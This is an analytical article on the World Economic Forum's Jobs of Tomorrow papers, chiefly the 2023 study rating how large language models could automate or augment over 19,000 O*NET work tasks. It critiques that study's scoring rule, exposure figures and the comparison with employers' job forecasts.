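# The World Economic Forum's Jobs of Tomorrow papers and their 2023 study of large language models

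## The papers in the series and what each one rests on

Jobs of Tomorrow is a series of papers on where new jobs may come from and how technology changes existing ones. The World Economic Forum, the Geneva organisation best known for its annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, publishes the series through its Centre for the New Economy and Society. The first paper came out in January 2020. The consultancy Accenture worked on the four papers published in 2022 and 2023. These include the best-known paper in the series, a September 2023 study of how large language models could affect more than 19,000 work tasks.

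The same centre produces the Future of Jobs Report, which is easily confused with the Jobs of Tomorrow papers. For that report, the Forum surveys large employers about how they expect jobs and skills to change over the next five years. The 2025 edition draws on more than 1,000 employers, according to the World Economic Forum's publications page, *Our insights and tools*. The Jobs of Tomorrow papers have no common method. Between them, they use job advertisements, an economic simulation, ratings of tasks and the opinions of an expert panel. The 2020 and 2025 papers also take some of their inputs from the Future of Jobs survey.

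A large language model (LLM) is an AI system, trained on very large amounts of text, that can read and produce language, including computer code. A task is one listed activity within an occupation, such as "negotiate contracts". The lists come from O*NET, a database sponsored by the US government that also records how often workers do each task. In these papers, exposure is the share of an occupation's work time spent on tasks that LLMs could either automate (perform instead of people) or augment (help people to do more productively). If people in an occupation spend 30% of their hours on tasks an LLM could take over and 20% on tasks they would do faster with one, the occupation's exposure is 50%. Exposure measures potential, whether or not employers adopt LLMs, so it does not show how many jobs will be lost.

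### Counting the jobs to come

The first paper, *Jobs of Tomorrow* (2020), draws on hiring and training data from companies: the professional network LinkedIn, the job-advertisement tracker Burning Glass Technologies and the online course provider Coursera. The World Economic Forum used the data to find "emerging" professions, meaning those that had grown most over the previous five years.

LinkedIn picked out the 20 fastest-growing roles in each of 20 large economies and dropped any role that was growing in only one of them, leaving 99. It then grouped these by their typical skills, using a weighting (TF-IDF) that favours skills common in one role and rare in others. The Forum kept 66 of the roles, in five clusters: data and AI; engineering and cloud computing; people and culture, which is mostly human resources; product development; and sales, marketing and content. Care work and green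 jobs had no comparable international data, so Burning Glass sorted its US job advertisements with the help of O*NET's categories and kept the 15 fastest-growing roles in each of these two fields. This made 96 "jobs of tomorrow" in seven clusters.

The Forum projected that 37% of the openings in these professions between 2020 and 2022 would be in care, 17% in sales, marketing and content, and 16% in data and AI. Green jobs came last, with under 2%. It expected 6.1 million openings worldwide. To reach that figure, it took the 133 million new jobs that its 2018 Future of Jobs Report had forecast for 2018–2022 and applied the clusters' share of all job opportunities, which it put at 506 in every 10,000 for 2020. It gives two different shares for 2022, 611 in the paper's summary and 715 in its table. The totals fit 715, since a quarter of 133 million is about 33 million jobs a year, and 7.15%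 of that is the 2.4 million that the Forum gives for 2022.

The global total depends on what employers told the Forum in 2018, and the care figure comes from applying a pattern in American job advertisements to the whole world. Advertisements also reflect openings, which are not all new jobs. The Forum notes that the United States had 39 million openings in 2018, in a labour market of 156 million people, and that many openings arise because someone has moved or retired. If care workers leave their jobs more often than data scientists do, care's share of advertisements will overstate its share of new jobs.

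The method also extends recent trends without modelling consumer demand, population or trade, as the Forum acknowledges. The projections date from January 2020, just before the pandemic disrupted all three. The method excludes shrinking occupations by design. The hiring data can show which job titles companies were hiring for and which skills went with them, in more detail than official statistics usually allow. Coursera's data is weaker evidence of what employers need, because it tracks what people already in these professions were studying, which better reflects what they like to learn. The top course among care workers, for example, was The Science of Well-Being, which teaches happiness and gratitude.

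The 2020 report was about which jobs were growing. The World Economic Forum's *Jobs of Tomorrow* (2022), the first paper with Accenture, argued for investment in "social jobs", meaning jobs in education, healthcare and care. Its preface describes it as the start of the white paper series, which makes the 2020 report a forerunner under the same name.

The argument rests on a simulation of the US economy. Accenture first set the size of the investment by a few standards: enough teachers to match the average student-to-teacher ratio in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries; childcare spending that rises to the Nordic average of $11,260 per child a year; and enough healthcare to cover a forecast unmet demand of 8.9% in 2030. The bill came to $1.3 trillion. An input-output model then traced where the money would go. Such a model starts from a table of how much each industry buys from every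 other industry to make one unit of its own product. With those purchases in a matrix A, the total output x that a given final demand f calls for is

x = (I − A)⁻¹ f

where I is the identity matrix. The result covers the original spending, the orders that suppliers receive, the orders that their suppliers receive, and so on down the chain. Accenture used a variant (type II) that treats households as one more industry, so that the wages of newly hired teachers and nurses also turn into demand. Output times workers per unit of output then gives jobs. The answer was $3.1 trillion of extra GDP and 11 million jobs by 2030, of which 4.2 million would be in teaching and close to 1 million outside the social sector altogether.

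This result assumes that someone spends the money and that industries keep buying from one another in the proportions shown in the OECD's tables. There may not be enough workers to fill the jobs. The Forum itself estimates that, at current rates of participation and employment, the United States would be 13.5 million employees short by 2030, which is more than the number of jobs the investment would create. It expects wages to rise as a result. That seems right, but higher wages also mean that the same $1.3 trillion hires fewer people, and the calculation's fixed proportions don't account for that.

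To model technology's effect on jobs, Accenture had experts judge how AI, robotics and other technologies would affect more than 300 typical work activities. From this it estimated how much working time in over 400 occupations technology would automate or augment. The study of LLMs a year later applied the same idea in much finer detail. To estimate the technology's value, Accenture ran a regression across nearly 10,000 companies and concluded that 1% more investment in it raises productivity by two percentage points. That is a very large effect, and a comparison between companies may only reflect the fact that productive companies invest more.

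The next paper, *Jobs of Tomorrow: Social and Green Jobs for Building Inclusive and Sustainable Economies* (2023), extended the count from one country to ten. The World Economic Forum published it on 12 January 2023. It covers the United States, China, India, Japan, Brazil, South Africa, Australia, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom. The Forum announced the results at Davos in *The Reskilling Revolution* (2023), which credits Accenture as its partner and estimates that 76 million more jobs would be needed by 2030. Business Today's *Davos 2023* (2023) divides these into 33 million in healthcare, 21 million in education, 10 million in care and 12 million in green jobs. The healthcare jobs would increase that workforce by 52%.

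The Forum calculated how many more workers social mobility and the green transition would require, not how many employers will hire. That number depends on the standard used to define need, and even the definition of a green job is loose. *Beyond green jobs*, which compares ways of counting them, puts the share of occupations that qualify anywhere from 0 to 74%, depending on the method. The Forum's own 2020 and 2023 figures cover different occupations, so they don't show a trend. In 2020 its green cluster included wind turbine technicians, solar installation managers and green marketers, with 117,200 openings worldwide. In 2023 about 11 million of the 12 million additional green workers needed were in agriculture, forestry and fishing, according to Business Today.

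### Language models, and the rest of the workforce

*Large Language Models and Jobs*, published by the Forum and Accenture in September 2023, sorts more than 19,000 tasks in 867 occupations by what an LLM could do with them. Earlier papers in the series counted jobs rather than breaking them into tasks.

In December 2023, the World Economic Forum, again working with Accenture, followed with a toolkit for businesses, *Jobs of Tomorrow Large Language Models and Jobs*. It starts from three worries about LLMs at work: that people will lose their jobs or see them change, that the remaining jobs will be worse, and that workers will lack the necessary skills. For each worry, it gives one strategy based on what workers know, one on how the company is organised, and one on what its culture rewards, making nine in all.

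| | Job change and displacement | Job quality | Skills and learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker awareness | Forecast which jobs will change and tell staff | Bring employees and diverse teams into the design of AI tools | Teach all staff the basics of LLMs |
| Organisational change | Run an internal job market | Govern the use of LLMs openly, with employee feedback | Hire and move people by skills, not degrees |
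| Norms and culture | Reward flexibility between roles | Make the benefits of LLMs better known | Offer apprenticeships, rotations and temporary assignments |

In an internal job market, a company whose clerical work is shrinking opens its vacancies and short projects to its own staff, so that clerks can see what else the firm needs and move before their old roles disappear. The case for this is partly financial. The Forum cites an estimate by the polling company Gallup that replacing a worker can cost more than twice their annual salary, while someone who moves internally already knows the business. Its example is the bank HSBC, which opened such a marketplace to about 200,000 employees. HSBC estimates that the scheme has "unlocked" over 170,000 hours of work, and about 45% of the projects cut across departments.

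Spread over 200,000 people, 170,000 hours is less than an hour each. More importantly, none of the figures measures how many workers lost a job to automation and found another through the marketplace, and there is no comparison with a similar bank that had no such scheme. The HSBC case comes from the Forum's own collection of case studies, and the other strategies have similar support. The example of workforce agility is Google's "20% time", which let engineers work on side projects but long predates LLMs. Accenture, a partner in the toolkit, appears in it twice as a model company. The statistic that 92% of companies which scale AI effectively use multidisciplinary teams would be informative only alongside the figure for companies that fail. The advice to make the benefits of LLMs better known, which the Forum files under job quality, would do more for adoption than for job quality. The toolkit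 is a sensible enough list of things a personnel department might try, but it contains no test of whether any of them works.

The series resumed in October 2025, after a gap of almost two years, and shifted its focus away from office work. The World Economic Forum's *Jobs of Tomorrow* (2025) opens by complaining that the debate about generative AI has been about desk workers. It covers four technologies (AI, robotics, energy technology, and networks and sensors) and seven job families: agriculture, construction, manufacturing, healthcare, transport and logistics, wholesale and retail trade, and business and management. Together these families employ almost 80% of the world's workers. Business and management, which includes the accountants, lawyers and executive assistants who figure in most arguments about LLMs, employs about 7%. Agriculture employs a quarter, with its share ranging from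 57% of workers in low-income economies to 3% in high-income ones.

Those proportions are more reliable than the paper's predictions. They come from the modelled estimates of the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for work, and show how many people are in each family. The predictions of how technology will affect those people are the judgement of the Global Future Council on Jobs and Frontier Technologies, a Forum panel of academics, company executives and officials. The council chose its four technologies by reviewing employers' answers in the Future of Jobs Report 2025 and pooling its members' experience. It did not rate tasks or estimate how many jobs would be gained or lost.

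The council reasons from examples, some of them good. In South America, drones carry cut banana bunches down from steep plantations, so each worker can harvest far more. The council expects less full automation in construction than in factories because every site is different. It argues that automation in healthcare should help to meet unmet demand rather than eliminate jobs, because staff are already short. It does not predict whether business and management will see large productivity gains or wholesale job losses, and says the outcome depends on whether employers use AI agents to cut costs or to do more.

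The examples vary in quality. The claim that AI can cut the time for some medical paperwork by 70–90% rests on an item about a robot dog on Marketplace, an American business radio programme. An example of automated invoicing comes from a customer story by Automation Anywhere, a software company whose co-founder co-chairs the council. The paper is useful mainly as a reminder of how many of the world's workers are in fields, shops and factories.

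The council planned to spend the rest of its 2025–2026 term on specific actions for employers, governments and technology developers. The World Economic Forum's list of publications can't confirm whether this led to another Jobs of Tomorrow paper, because its section on trends in work omits even the October 2025 paper. The latest paper from the series in that section is the December 2023 toolkit.

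## How the 2023 paper rated tasks

All the results in the September 2023 paper depend on how its researchers sorted 19,265 tasks from O*NET into four classes. The first two, automation and augmentation, together make up exposure. The third, "lower potential", covers language tasks that people would keep doing with no significant effect from LLMs. The fourth, non-language tasks, covers work such as loading goods or styling hair, which the paper treats as unaffected. The World Economic Forum describes the procedure in a short appendix.

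### Four questions, asked twice

A person and GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, each answered four questions about every task, giving 1 for yes and 0 for no:

1. Does the task need intensive use of language, whether natural, mathematical or computer language?
2. Does it need people to deal with each other in real time, in person or online?
3. Is it non-routine or ill-defined, so that someone has to make sense of complex, unstructured information?
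4. Do law, ethics or social convention require a person, for instance because of legal, financial or health risks?

If both raters say no to the first question, the task is a non-language task and the other answers don't matter. If either says yes, the scores on the last three questions add up to a total between 0 and 6. A total of 0 means automation, 1 or 2 means augmentation, and 3 or more means lower potential. Each yes to one of the last three questions therefore counts as a reason to keep a person on the task.

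The table applies the rule to three invented tasks. In each pair of scores, the person's comes first and GPT-4's second.

| | Match invoices to purchase orders | Write the minutes of a board meeting | Negotiate a divorce settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-based? | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Real-time human exchange? | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Non-routine or ill-defined? | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Person required? | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
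| Total of the last three | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Class | Automation | Augmentation | Lower potential |

The human rater answers yes when asked whether convention calls for a company secretary to vouch for the minutes, and GPT-4 answers no. Automation requires six zeros, so this single yes moves the task to augmentation. If GPT-4 had also answered yes, the total would be 2 and the task would still be classed as augmentation. A third yes, perhaps because a rater thought the discussion too tangled to summarise by routine, would move the task to lower potential.

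Six yes-or-no scores can combine in 64 ways. One combination leads to automation, 21 to augmentation and 42 to lower potential, so the test for automation is demanding. These counts don't predict how many tasks end up in each class, because the combinations aren't equally likely.

The rule also makes it easier to lower a rating by mistake than to raise one. One mistaken yes lowers the rating of a task with no barriers (from 0 yeses to 1) or one agreed barrier (from 2 to 3). Raising a rating takes two mistaken noes (from 2 yeses to 0, or from 4 to 2). If each rater wrongly sees a barrier 5% of the time, independently of the other, the chance that a task with no barriers gets six zeros is 0.95⁶, or about 74%, so roughly a quarter of such tasks would be rated as augmentation.

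The two raters were not independent, because the researchers gave GPT-4 examples that people had already tagged, then "re-trained" it on the tags it had first got wrong. Some of the agreement between the raters therefore comes from teaching GPT-4 to answer as the researchers did. The paper doesn't report how often GPT-4 and the human raters still disagreed, how many people tagged the tasks, or whether they agreed with one another.

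The paper classed 9,934 of the 19,265 tasks (52%) as language-based and the other 9,331 as non-language. It rated 4,646 of the language-based tasks (24% of all tasks) as open to automation or augmentation, and the remaining 5,288 as having lower potential. Its overview chart divides the 4,646 into 3,211 and 1,435, under the words "augmentable and automatable tasks". If the numbers follow the order of the words, LLMs could augment 3,211 tasks and automate 1,435, or about 7% of all tasks. That would fit a rule that makes it hard for a task to qualify as automatable, but the order of the words is weak evidence.

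### From tasks to occupations and industries

The researchers next worked out how much of each occupation's time goes on tasks in each class. The paper explains this in words, which amount to the following. Let w(j, t) be the share of work time that people in occupation j spend on task t, with the shares for each occupation adding up to 1. The share of time in class k is

S(j, k) = Σ w(j, t), summed over the tasks t in class k

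and the occupation's exposure is

E(j) = S(j, automation) + S(j, augmentation).

For an industry i, the researchers averaged the exposure of its occupations, weighted by the number of people n(i, j) whom the industry employs in each occupation in the United States:

E(i) = Σ n(i, j) E(j) / Σ n(i, j), summed over the occupations j.

The World Economic Forum uses software developers and human resource managers as worked examples. Software developers spend 28.7% of their time on tasks open to automation, such as analysing data to improve operations, and 43.2% on tasks open to augmentation, such as preparing instructional materials, giving them an exposure of 71.9%. Human resource managers spend 16.1% of their time on tasks open to automation and 22.2% on tasks open to augmentation, giving them an exposure of 38.3%. They spend the other 61.7% on tasks with lower potential, such as interviewing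 people. An industry of 300 software developers and 100 human resource managers would have an exposure of 63.5%.

The paper says an occupation has high potential for transformation if its exposure is above 50%. Software developers are far enough above this threshold, and human resource managers far enough below it, that a few different ratings wouldn't change the result. The threshold is less useful for predicting the kind of change, because it counts automated and augmented hours equally. An occupation that LLMs could mostly replace and one that they could only assist can both qualify.

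These percentages are shares of time. The World Economic Forum's *Automation or augmentation?* (2023), an article about the paper, misreports them as shares of tasks when it says that LLMs could automate 28.7% of a software developer's tasks. The two shares can differ because a developer might spend 28.7% of the week on just one of twenty tasks.

The time shares are estimates. The researchers derived them from O*NET's task frequencies but didn't publish the conversion. If a job consisted of a five-minute check every day and a report that takes all of Friday, the check would account for five of the six task occasions in a five-day week, or 83%, but only about 5% of the working time. If an LLM could do only the check, the job's exposure would be about 5% measured by time and 83% measured by a simple count of occasions. The researchers may well have used something better than a simple count,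 but the paper doesn't give enough detail to tell.

Both the task lists and the employment figures are American. The paper says that work on more than ten other countries was "in progress". Accenture's *Work, workforce, workers*, published in 2024, extended a similar analysis to 22 countries by combining O*NET with national employment data. For a study of Australia, Accenture matched the American occupations to Australian ones. National employment data accounts for some countries having more farmers and fewer office workers than the United States, but not for differences in what people in the same occupation do. A bookkeeper in Colombia, one of the 22 countries, may spend more of the day on paper records or with customers than one in Ohio, but a method that uses the American task list would give them similar scores.

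### What the ratings leave out

GPT-4 rated the tasks, but neither it nor any other model attempted them. Six zeros therefore show only that neither rater saw any of three particular reasons to keep a person, not that an LLM could take over the task. The four questions don't cover whether an LLM would make too many mistakes, cost more than the clerk it replaces or lack access to the records it needs.

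Similarly, the researchers inferred augmentation from a score of 1 or 2 rather than measuring whether LLMs made people more productive. The paper cites outside evidence, including a study in which GitHub's Copilot, an AI programming assistant, raised programmers' productivity by 56%, but the researchers didn't use this evidence in the ratings.

The rule assumes that the more a task needs a person, the less an LLM can help that person, though these are separate questions. The divorce negotiation in the table scores 6, so the rule puts it among the tasks on which LLMs have no significant effect. Yet a lawyer preparing for it might save hours by having an LLM summarise the couple's finances and draft the terms. The method can count that preparation only if O*NET lists it as a separate task rather than as part of "negotiate a settlement". The rule also counts a task with a single barrier as augmentation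 even if an LLM is no help with it.

Some of the published examples are hard to reconcile with the questions. For example, "Manage budgets or finances" is listed as an automatable task for human resource managers. Under the rule, both raters must have decided that managing a budget is routine, needs no real-time contact with other people and carries no financial risk that calls for a person. But the fourth question gives financial risk as an example of a reason to answer yes.

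"Evaluate patient or client condition or treatment options" appears under augmentation, which allows at most two yeses out of six. If both raters thought that the risk to health required a person, the task could stay in that class only if neither thought that it involved talking to the patient or was ever non-routine. These phrases may be headings for groups of narrower tasks with different scores, which would explain the oddities. The paper doesn't specify whether they are, and its table of examples covers only two dozen tasks, so readers can't check the rest.

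In response to doubts about accuracy, the researchers say they settled any remaining disagreement between people and GPT-4 in favour of lower impact, "to err on the conservative side". The scoring rule is somewhat conservative, since a mistaken yes lowers a rating more than a mistaken no raises it. But it isn't clear when they took this extra step, because adding the scores already counts a split vote as 1. If they had first settled split votes by treating every disputed barrier as real, the two raters' scores would always match and the total could only be 0, 2, 4 or 6, so the odd-numbered totals in the published rule would never occur.

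The order of adding scores and settling disputes affects the results. If two of the barriers get one vote each, adding the scores gives 2, which is augmentation, but settling the disputes first gives 4, which is lower potential. Of the 21 combinations that lead to augmentation, 12 are of this kind. On the language question, the published rule keeps a task in after a single yes, although the cautious choice after a split vote would be to class it as non-language. A task that the person considered physical work could therefore end up as automation if GPT-4 rated it language-based and neither rater marked a barrier.

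When the paper's cautious rule moves a doubtful task from automation to augmentation, the automation figure falls, the augmentation figure rises and exposure stays the same. Exposure falls only when a task moves to the "lower potential" or "non-language" category. The rule therefore tends to make LLMs look more like assistants than replacements, whether or not they are.

### Two sets of questions and two borrowed numbers

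The appendix contains two versions of the questions, and the list above follows the one in its main text. The other is in a flow chart headed "Prompt", where the test for language is whether a task requires "a certain level" of ability, a much easier condition to meet than intensive use. The next question is whether the task needs knowledge to solve ambiguous problems creatively, to work with others in real time, or "to validate outputs with small and medium-sized enterprises". The last phrase makes no sense as a test of automation and is apparently a wrong expansion of "SME", which should read "subject-matter experts".

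Even with that correction, the question in the chart differs from the one in the text. An advertising slogan may need an expert's approval even though no law requires it, and a marriage ceremony may legally need an officiant but no expert check. The chart's heading suggests that it shows the instructions given to GPT-4. If the people followed the main text, they and GPT-4 were answering different questions, and some of their disagreements would reflect the wording rather than the task. The paper doesn't specify which version the people or GPT-4 used.

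The chart also differs from the text by counting barriers instead of adding up scores. In the chart, no barriers means automation, one means augmentation, and two or more mean lower potential. The two methods give the same result whenever the raters agree. They can give different results when two barriers have one vote each, which is also the case in which the timing of the tie-break matters.

According to the paper's endnotes, its most quoted number, that 62% of work time involves language tasks, comes from Accenture's *A new era of generative AI for everyone*, published earlier in 2023, rather than from these ratings. For that report, Accenture used a much coarser list of 332 tasks, picked out 200 by hand as related to language and weighted them by US employment in 2021. The joint paper gives the result once as 62% and elsewhere as "up to 62%". In a statement to a US Senate forum that November,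 Accenture (2023) cited the joint paper as the source of the number, although the joint paper had taken it from Accenture.

The claim that LLMs could affect 40% of working hours also comes from the earlier report. Accenture estimated that LLMs could automate or augment 65% of the time spent on language tasks, which make up 62% of working time, and 65% of 62% is about 40%. The World Economic Forum (2023) reported the 40% as Accenture's estimate in May 2023, four months before the joint paper. Fortune (2023) did the same and stressed that the figure did not mean 40% of jobs would be lost.

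In its December 2023 toolkit, the World Economic Forum credits the 40% figure to the joint paper. It writes that the September study found that LLMs could transform "40%" of working hours, and a few pages later changes this to "over 40%". The introduction has "up to 40%", which rules out more than 40% and is not a firm estimate. O'Reilly (2024), who co-signed the joint paper's foreword for Accenture, also credits the figure to the joint research in *How using genAI to fuse creativity and technology could reshape the way*. Morley Ryan (2023), an Accenture contributor to the joint paper, kept the figure separate from the paper in *Testimony of Mary Kate Morley Ryan*. She told a Senate subcommittee that "we believe" the 40% figure, and turned to the joint paper only afterwards.

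The September paper gives exposure for occupations and for business functions such as finance, but its text contains no total for all working hours. That total can't be calculated from the number of exposed tasks alone. The 4,646 exposed tasks are 24% of the list, but they could fill 40% of working hours if they take longer than other tasks or belong to occupations with more workers. The researchers had the data to calculate a total for the United States and may have done so without including it in the paper.

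The two studies seem to disagree about what LLMs would do with the exposed work. In Accenture's earlier report, the 40% consists of 31% automation and 9% augmentation. In the joint paper, augmentable tasks probably outnumber automatable ones by more than two to one. Accenture's figures are shares of hours, while the joint paper counts tasks, which may account for some of the difference. The definition of automation also changed. The earlier report counted a task as automation if LLMs could do it with "reduced involvement" from a worker, whereas the joint paper did so only if no one saw any need for a person. The joint paper could therefore have classed as augmentation in September much of what Accenture called automation in the spring, even if the technology had not changed.

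## Which occupations ranked as most exposed, and how employers' forecasts compared

In its September 2023 paper, the World Economic Forum ranked occupations separately for each class of exposure, by the share of work time in that class. Credit authorizers, checkers and clerks, who check customers' credit records and approve charges, ranked highest for automation. The Forum estimated that LLMs could take over 81% of their working time.

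| Class | Highest-ranked occupations |
|---|---|
| Automation | Credit authorizers, checkers and clerks 81%; management analysts 70%; telemarketers 68%; statistical assistants 61%; tellers 60% |
| Augmentation | Insurance underwriters 100%; bioengineers and biomedical engineers 84%; mathematicians 80%; editors 72% |
| Lower potential | Educational, guidance and career counsellors 84%; clergy 84%; paralegals and legal assistants 83%; home health aides 75% |

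Dishwashers, roustabouts on oil rigs and several other occupations have no language tasks. Most of the rankings follow the expected pattern, with clerks in the first row and people who counsel or care for others in the last, but a few placings are much harder to explain.

### Management analysts, paralegals and other surprises

Management analysts, a category that includes management consultants, ranked second for automation. The World Economic Forum's article summarising the paper left them out and named telemarketers next after credit authorizers. Management analysts' work doesn't look routine. O*NET OnLine's *Management Analysts* lists developing solutions from the data they gather and conferring with staff to make sure new systems work among their tasks. Peirce College's *Career Details*, which reproduces O*NET data, adds interviewing staff, observing them on site and training them.

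Management analysts' high rating probably comes from the analysis and paperwork in their job. The World Economic Forum lists "analyse data to improve operations" and documenting procedures as examples of automatable tasks, and both are close to what a consultant does between meetings. Interviews and training sessions need real-time contact with people. If both raters recognised this, those tasks scored at least 2 and couldn't count as automation, so they would have to fit into the remaining 30% of working time. The rule also implies that neither rater saw anything non-routine or ill-defined in the tasks that fill the other 70%, which is surprising because companies hire consultants to work out what is going wrong. WorldatWork's *Management Analysts* gives a US projection of 9% growth in the occupation between 2024 and 2034.

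Paralegals were at the other extreme, with only 17% of their time exposed, although much of their job is finding, summarising and drafting documents. This is most likely because raters were asked whether law, ethics or convention requires a person to do the task. If both raters answered yes because of the legal risk, a task scored 2, and one more yes for any reason moved it to lower potential. Consistent with this, title examiners, who search property records, are also among the 15 least exposed occupations. If this explanation is right, the rating reflects the need for a person to answer for a paralegal's work, and is weak evidence of whether an LLM could speed it up.

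It is hard to see how the raters applied that question consistently, though. Forensic science technicians, whose findings can end up in court, are among the 15 occupations with the most automatable time, all at 53% or more. The ratings for telemarketers raise a similar problem with the question about real-time human exchange. If both raters had answered yes for every phone call, no call could have counted as automation. So unless telemarketers spend less than a third of their time on calls, at least one rater must have answered no for some calls, and both must have answered no for any call that counted as automation. Perhaps they took the question to mean whether the customer needs to talk to a human.

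Insurance underwriters and credit authorizers both help decide whether a financial company should take on a risk. Under the rule, the underwriters' score of 100% for augmentation means that every one of their tasks received one or two yeses. Credit authorizers spend 81% of their time on tasks that received none, even though financial risk is one of the examples in the fourth question. Underwriting may well call for more judgement, but a single yes per task is enough to move an occupation from the top of one ranking to the top of the other.

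### Industries, functions and new roles

The World Economic Forum found that financial services and capital markets was the most exposed industry, followed by insurance and pensions. Information technology and digital communications came next, then media, entertainment and sports. It also grouped occupations by business function, and Voronoi's *The Occupational Groups Most Impacted by AI* lists the results for all eight functions: information technology 73%, finance 70%, customer sales 67%, operations 65%, human resources 57%, marketing 56%, legal 46% and supply chain 43%. Human resources passes the 50% threshold for high potential even though human resource managers are at only 38.3%, presumably because the payroll clerks and assistants in the same function raise the average.

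The most exposed industries have high potential for both automation and augmentation. The Forum concludes from this that LLMs will change the nature of work but "will not necessarily reduce the total number of jobs". They might not, but high potential for both isn't evidence either way. A bank could automate its clerks' work and also need fewer analysts once they have an LLM's help.

The paper predicts five groups of new roles:

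- AI model and prompt engineers, including the people who design chips and keep data centres supplied with power
- interface and interaction designers, who adapt LLMs to particular users and uses, such as tutoring
- AI content creators, who use LLMs to produce anything from training material to film plots
- data curators and trainers, who check the quality of the text that models learn from
- ethics and governance specialists, who test models before release, and the regulators and lawyers who oversee them

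The World Economic Forum's *We often hear that AI will take our jobs* (2023) sorts the new occupations it predicts into "trainers", who build the models, "explainers", who make them usable, and "sustainers", who make sure people use them well. These predictions don't come from the task ratings, which can't reveal new occupations because O*NET lists tasks that people already do. The Forum calls the groups illustrative and doesn't estimate how many people each would employ.

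As an example of how an existing job might change, the World Economic Forum cites an analysis that divided customer service into 13 core tasks. Four would stay the same, generative AI could fully automate another four, and it could help people with the remaining five. Five new tasks would appear, such as testing the system for bias and monitoring data privacy. Whether employment would stay the same depends on how many hours the new tasks take, which the task count doesn't show.

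### What employers expected

The Forum compared the exposure ratings with employers' forecasts of which jobs would grow or shrink, using the survey behind its *Future of Jobs Report 2023* (2023). Senior executives at 803 companies, which together employed more than 11.3 million people in 45 economies, answered the survey between November 2022 and February 2023. It targeted large companies, with a threshold of 100 employees, and did not cover small firms, the public sector or informal work. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, but GPT-4, the model behind the ratings, came out in March 2023, after the employers had made their forecasts.

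Respondents named up to three roles that employed many of their staff and that they expected to grow, up to three that they expected to become redundant, and up to three that they expected to stay stable. They did the same for specialised roles with few staff. For each of the six groups, they then gave its share of the company's workforce at the time and the share they expected in 2027. If f(r, j) is the share that respondent r gave for the group containing role j, expected net growth is

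g(j) = Σ [f₂₀₂₇(r, j) − f₂₀₂₃(r, j)] / Σ f₂₀₂₃(r, j), summed over the respondents r

with the change for stable roles set to zero. Suppose one bank expects its share of tellers to fall from 20% to 10%, a second expects a fall from 10% to 6%, and a third has a stable 10%. The shares fall by 14 points in total from a starting total of 40, so expected net growth is −35%.

Respondents gave one share for each group of roles, so a bank that listed tellers, data entry clerks and secretaries as its redundant roles gave a single answer for all three. The forecasts for these jobs may therefore be similar partly because the same answers were counted for each job. A falling share also doesn't necessarily mean fewer jobs. A bank that kept 100 tellers while growing from 1,000 employees to 2,000 would report a drop from 10% to 5%, which the formula turns into a 50% decline. The Forum describes no correction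 for this.

### Setting exposure beside expected growth

The 2023 paper's chart of exposure against growth groups jobs into three boxes, for highest augmentation, lower potential and highest automation. To draw it, the World Economic Forum converted O*NET's occupations into the survey's broader job categories. The shares of work time below come from the paper's discussion of the chart.

| Job | Share of work time | Forum's label for the share | Expected net growth |
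|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers and related clerks | 87% | Automation | −41% |
| Data entry clerks | 58% | Automation | −36% |
| Administrative and executive secretaries | 69% | Automation | −34% |
| AI and machine learning specialists | 75% | Augmentation | +39% |
| Data analysts and scientists | 84% | Augmentation | +31% |
| Database and network professionals | 83% | Augmentation | +14% |
| University and higher education teachers | 41% | Lower potential | +10% |

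Several of these labels must be wrong. In the paper's own ranking, tellers score 60% for automation, not 87%. Grouping them with "related clerks" can't explain the difference, because an average can't exceed its highest member and no occupation in the paper scores above 81% for automation. The 69% for secretaries is also too high, since only credit authorizers and management analysts score that high for automation. For augmentation, data analysts at 84% and database professionals at 83% would outrank mathematicians, who came third with 80%.

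The figures make sense as total exposure, meaning automation plus augmentation, and the chart labels its vertical axis "exposure". Tellers alone appear to total 93% in the ranking, so a wider category that includes related clerks could well average 87%. The 41% for university teachers is probably exposure too. If it were the share of time with lower potential, most of the remaining 59% would be exposed, and the job would hardly be among the least exposed.

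Read this way, exposure barely predicts which of these jobs employers expected to grow. Bank tellers and data analysts have nearly the same exposure, but employers expected bank teller jobs to shrink by 41% and data analyst jobs to grow by 31%. The Forum reports a positive association with expected growth for augmentation and a negative one for automation, and this result therefore depends on whether each job is classified under augmentation or automation.

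Some of the classifications look doubtful. The order of the chart's labels suggests that management analysts are in the augmentation box, although they rank second overall for automation. The conversion to broader categories may have changed the balance of their work, but the Forum doesn't publish the conversion. In the survey, employers placed management analysts next to general managers and marketing professionals, far from the shrinking clerical jobs, so putting them in the automation box would have weakened the pattern. The discussion also describes data entry clerks first as a leading case of automation and then as an augmentation job with low expected growth.

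The Forum acknowledges some exceptions. Employers expected securities and finance dealers and brokers to grow despite their high potential for automation, and had low expectations for web developers despite their high potential for augmentation. The Forum doesn't discuss the most awkward case, insurance underwriters, who were the only occupation with 100% augmentation but appear among the declining jobs in its survey results, ahead of telemarketers. Graphic designers, another augmentation job, were just outside the ten fastest-declining roles by the 2025 edition, as CFO Brew's *WEF expects divergent effect of AI and technology on global workforce* (2025) reported.

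### Does the agreement confirm the ratings?

The World Economic Forum takes what the ratings and the survey have in common as a sign of "fundamental shifts" in work, and in its press release it presents the new data as reinforcing the earlier report (World Economic Forum, 2023). The ratings and the survey do agree about clerks. Employers expected machines to do 65% of information and data processing by 2027 but only 35% of reasoning and decision-making. The task ratings divide the work in roughly the same way.

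Both sources report expectations, however, and they may share an assumption. The raters looked for routine tasks because they expected LLMs to take those over, and employers had long believed that routine office work would decline. According to the World Economic Forum, data entry clerks, secretaries and bookkeeping clerks were also among the declining roles in its 2016, 2018 and 2020 reports, all published before ChatGPT was released. Employers also expected fewer security guards and building caretakers, whose work LLMs barely affect, so they clearly had other causes in mind.

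Employers had not been good at predicting the pace of automation either. In 2020 they expected machines to perform 47% of business tasks by 2025. In the 2023 survey they put the current figure at 34%, only one percentage point higher than in 2020, and lowered their forecast to 42% by 2027. Their views still carry some weight, since a bank that plans to close branches knows something about its future need for tellers. The agreement on clerical jobs mainly shows that the ratings match what large employers already believed.

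### Can augmentation create jobs?

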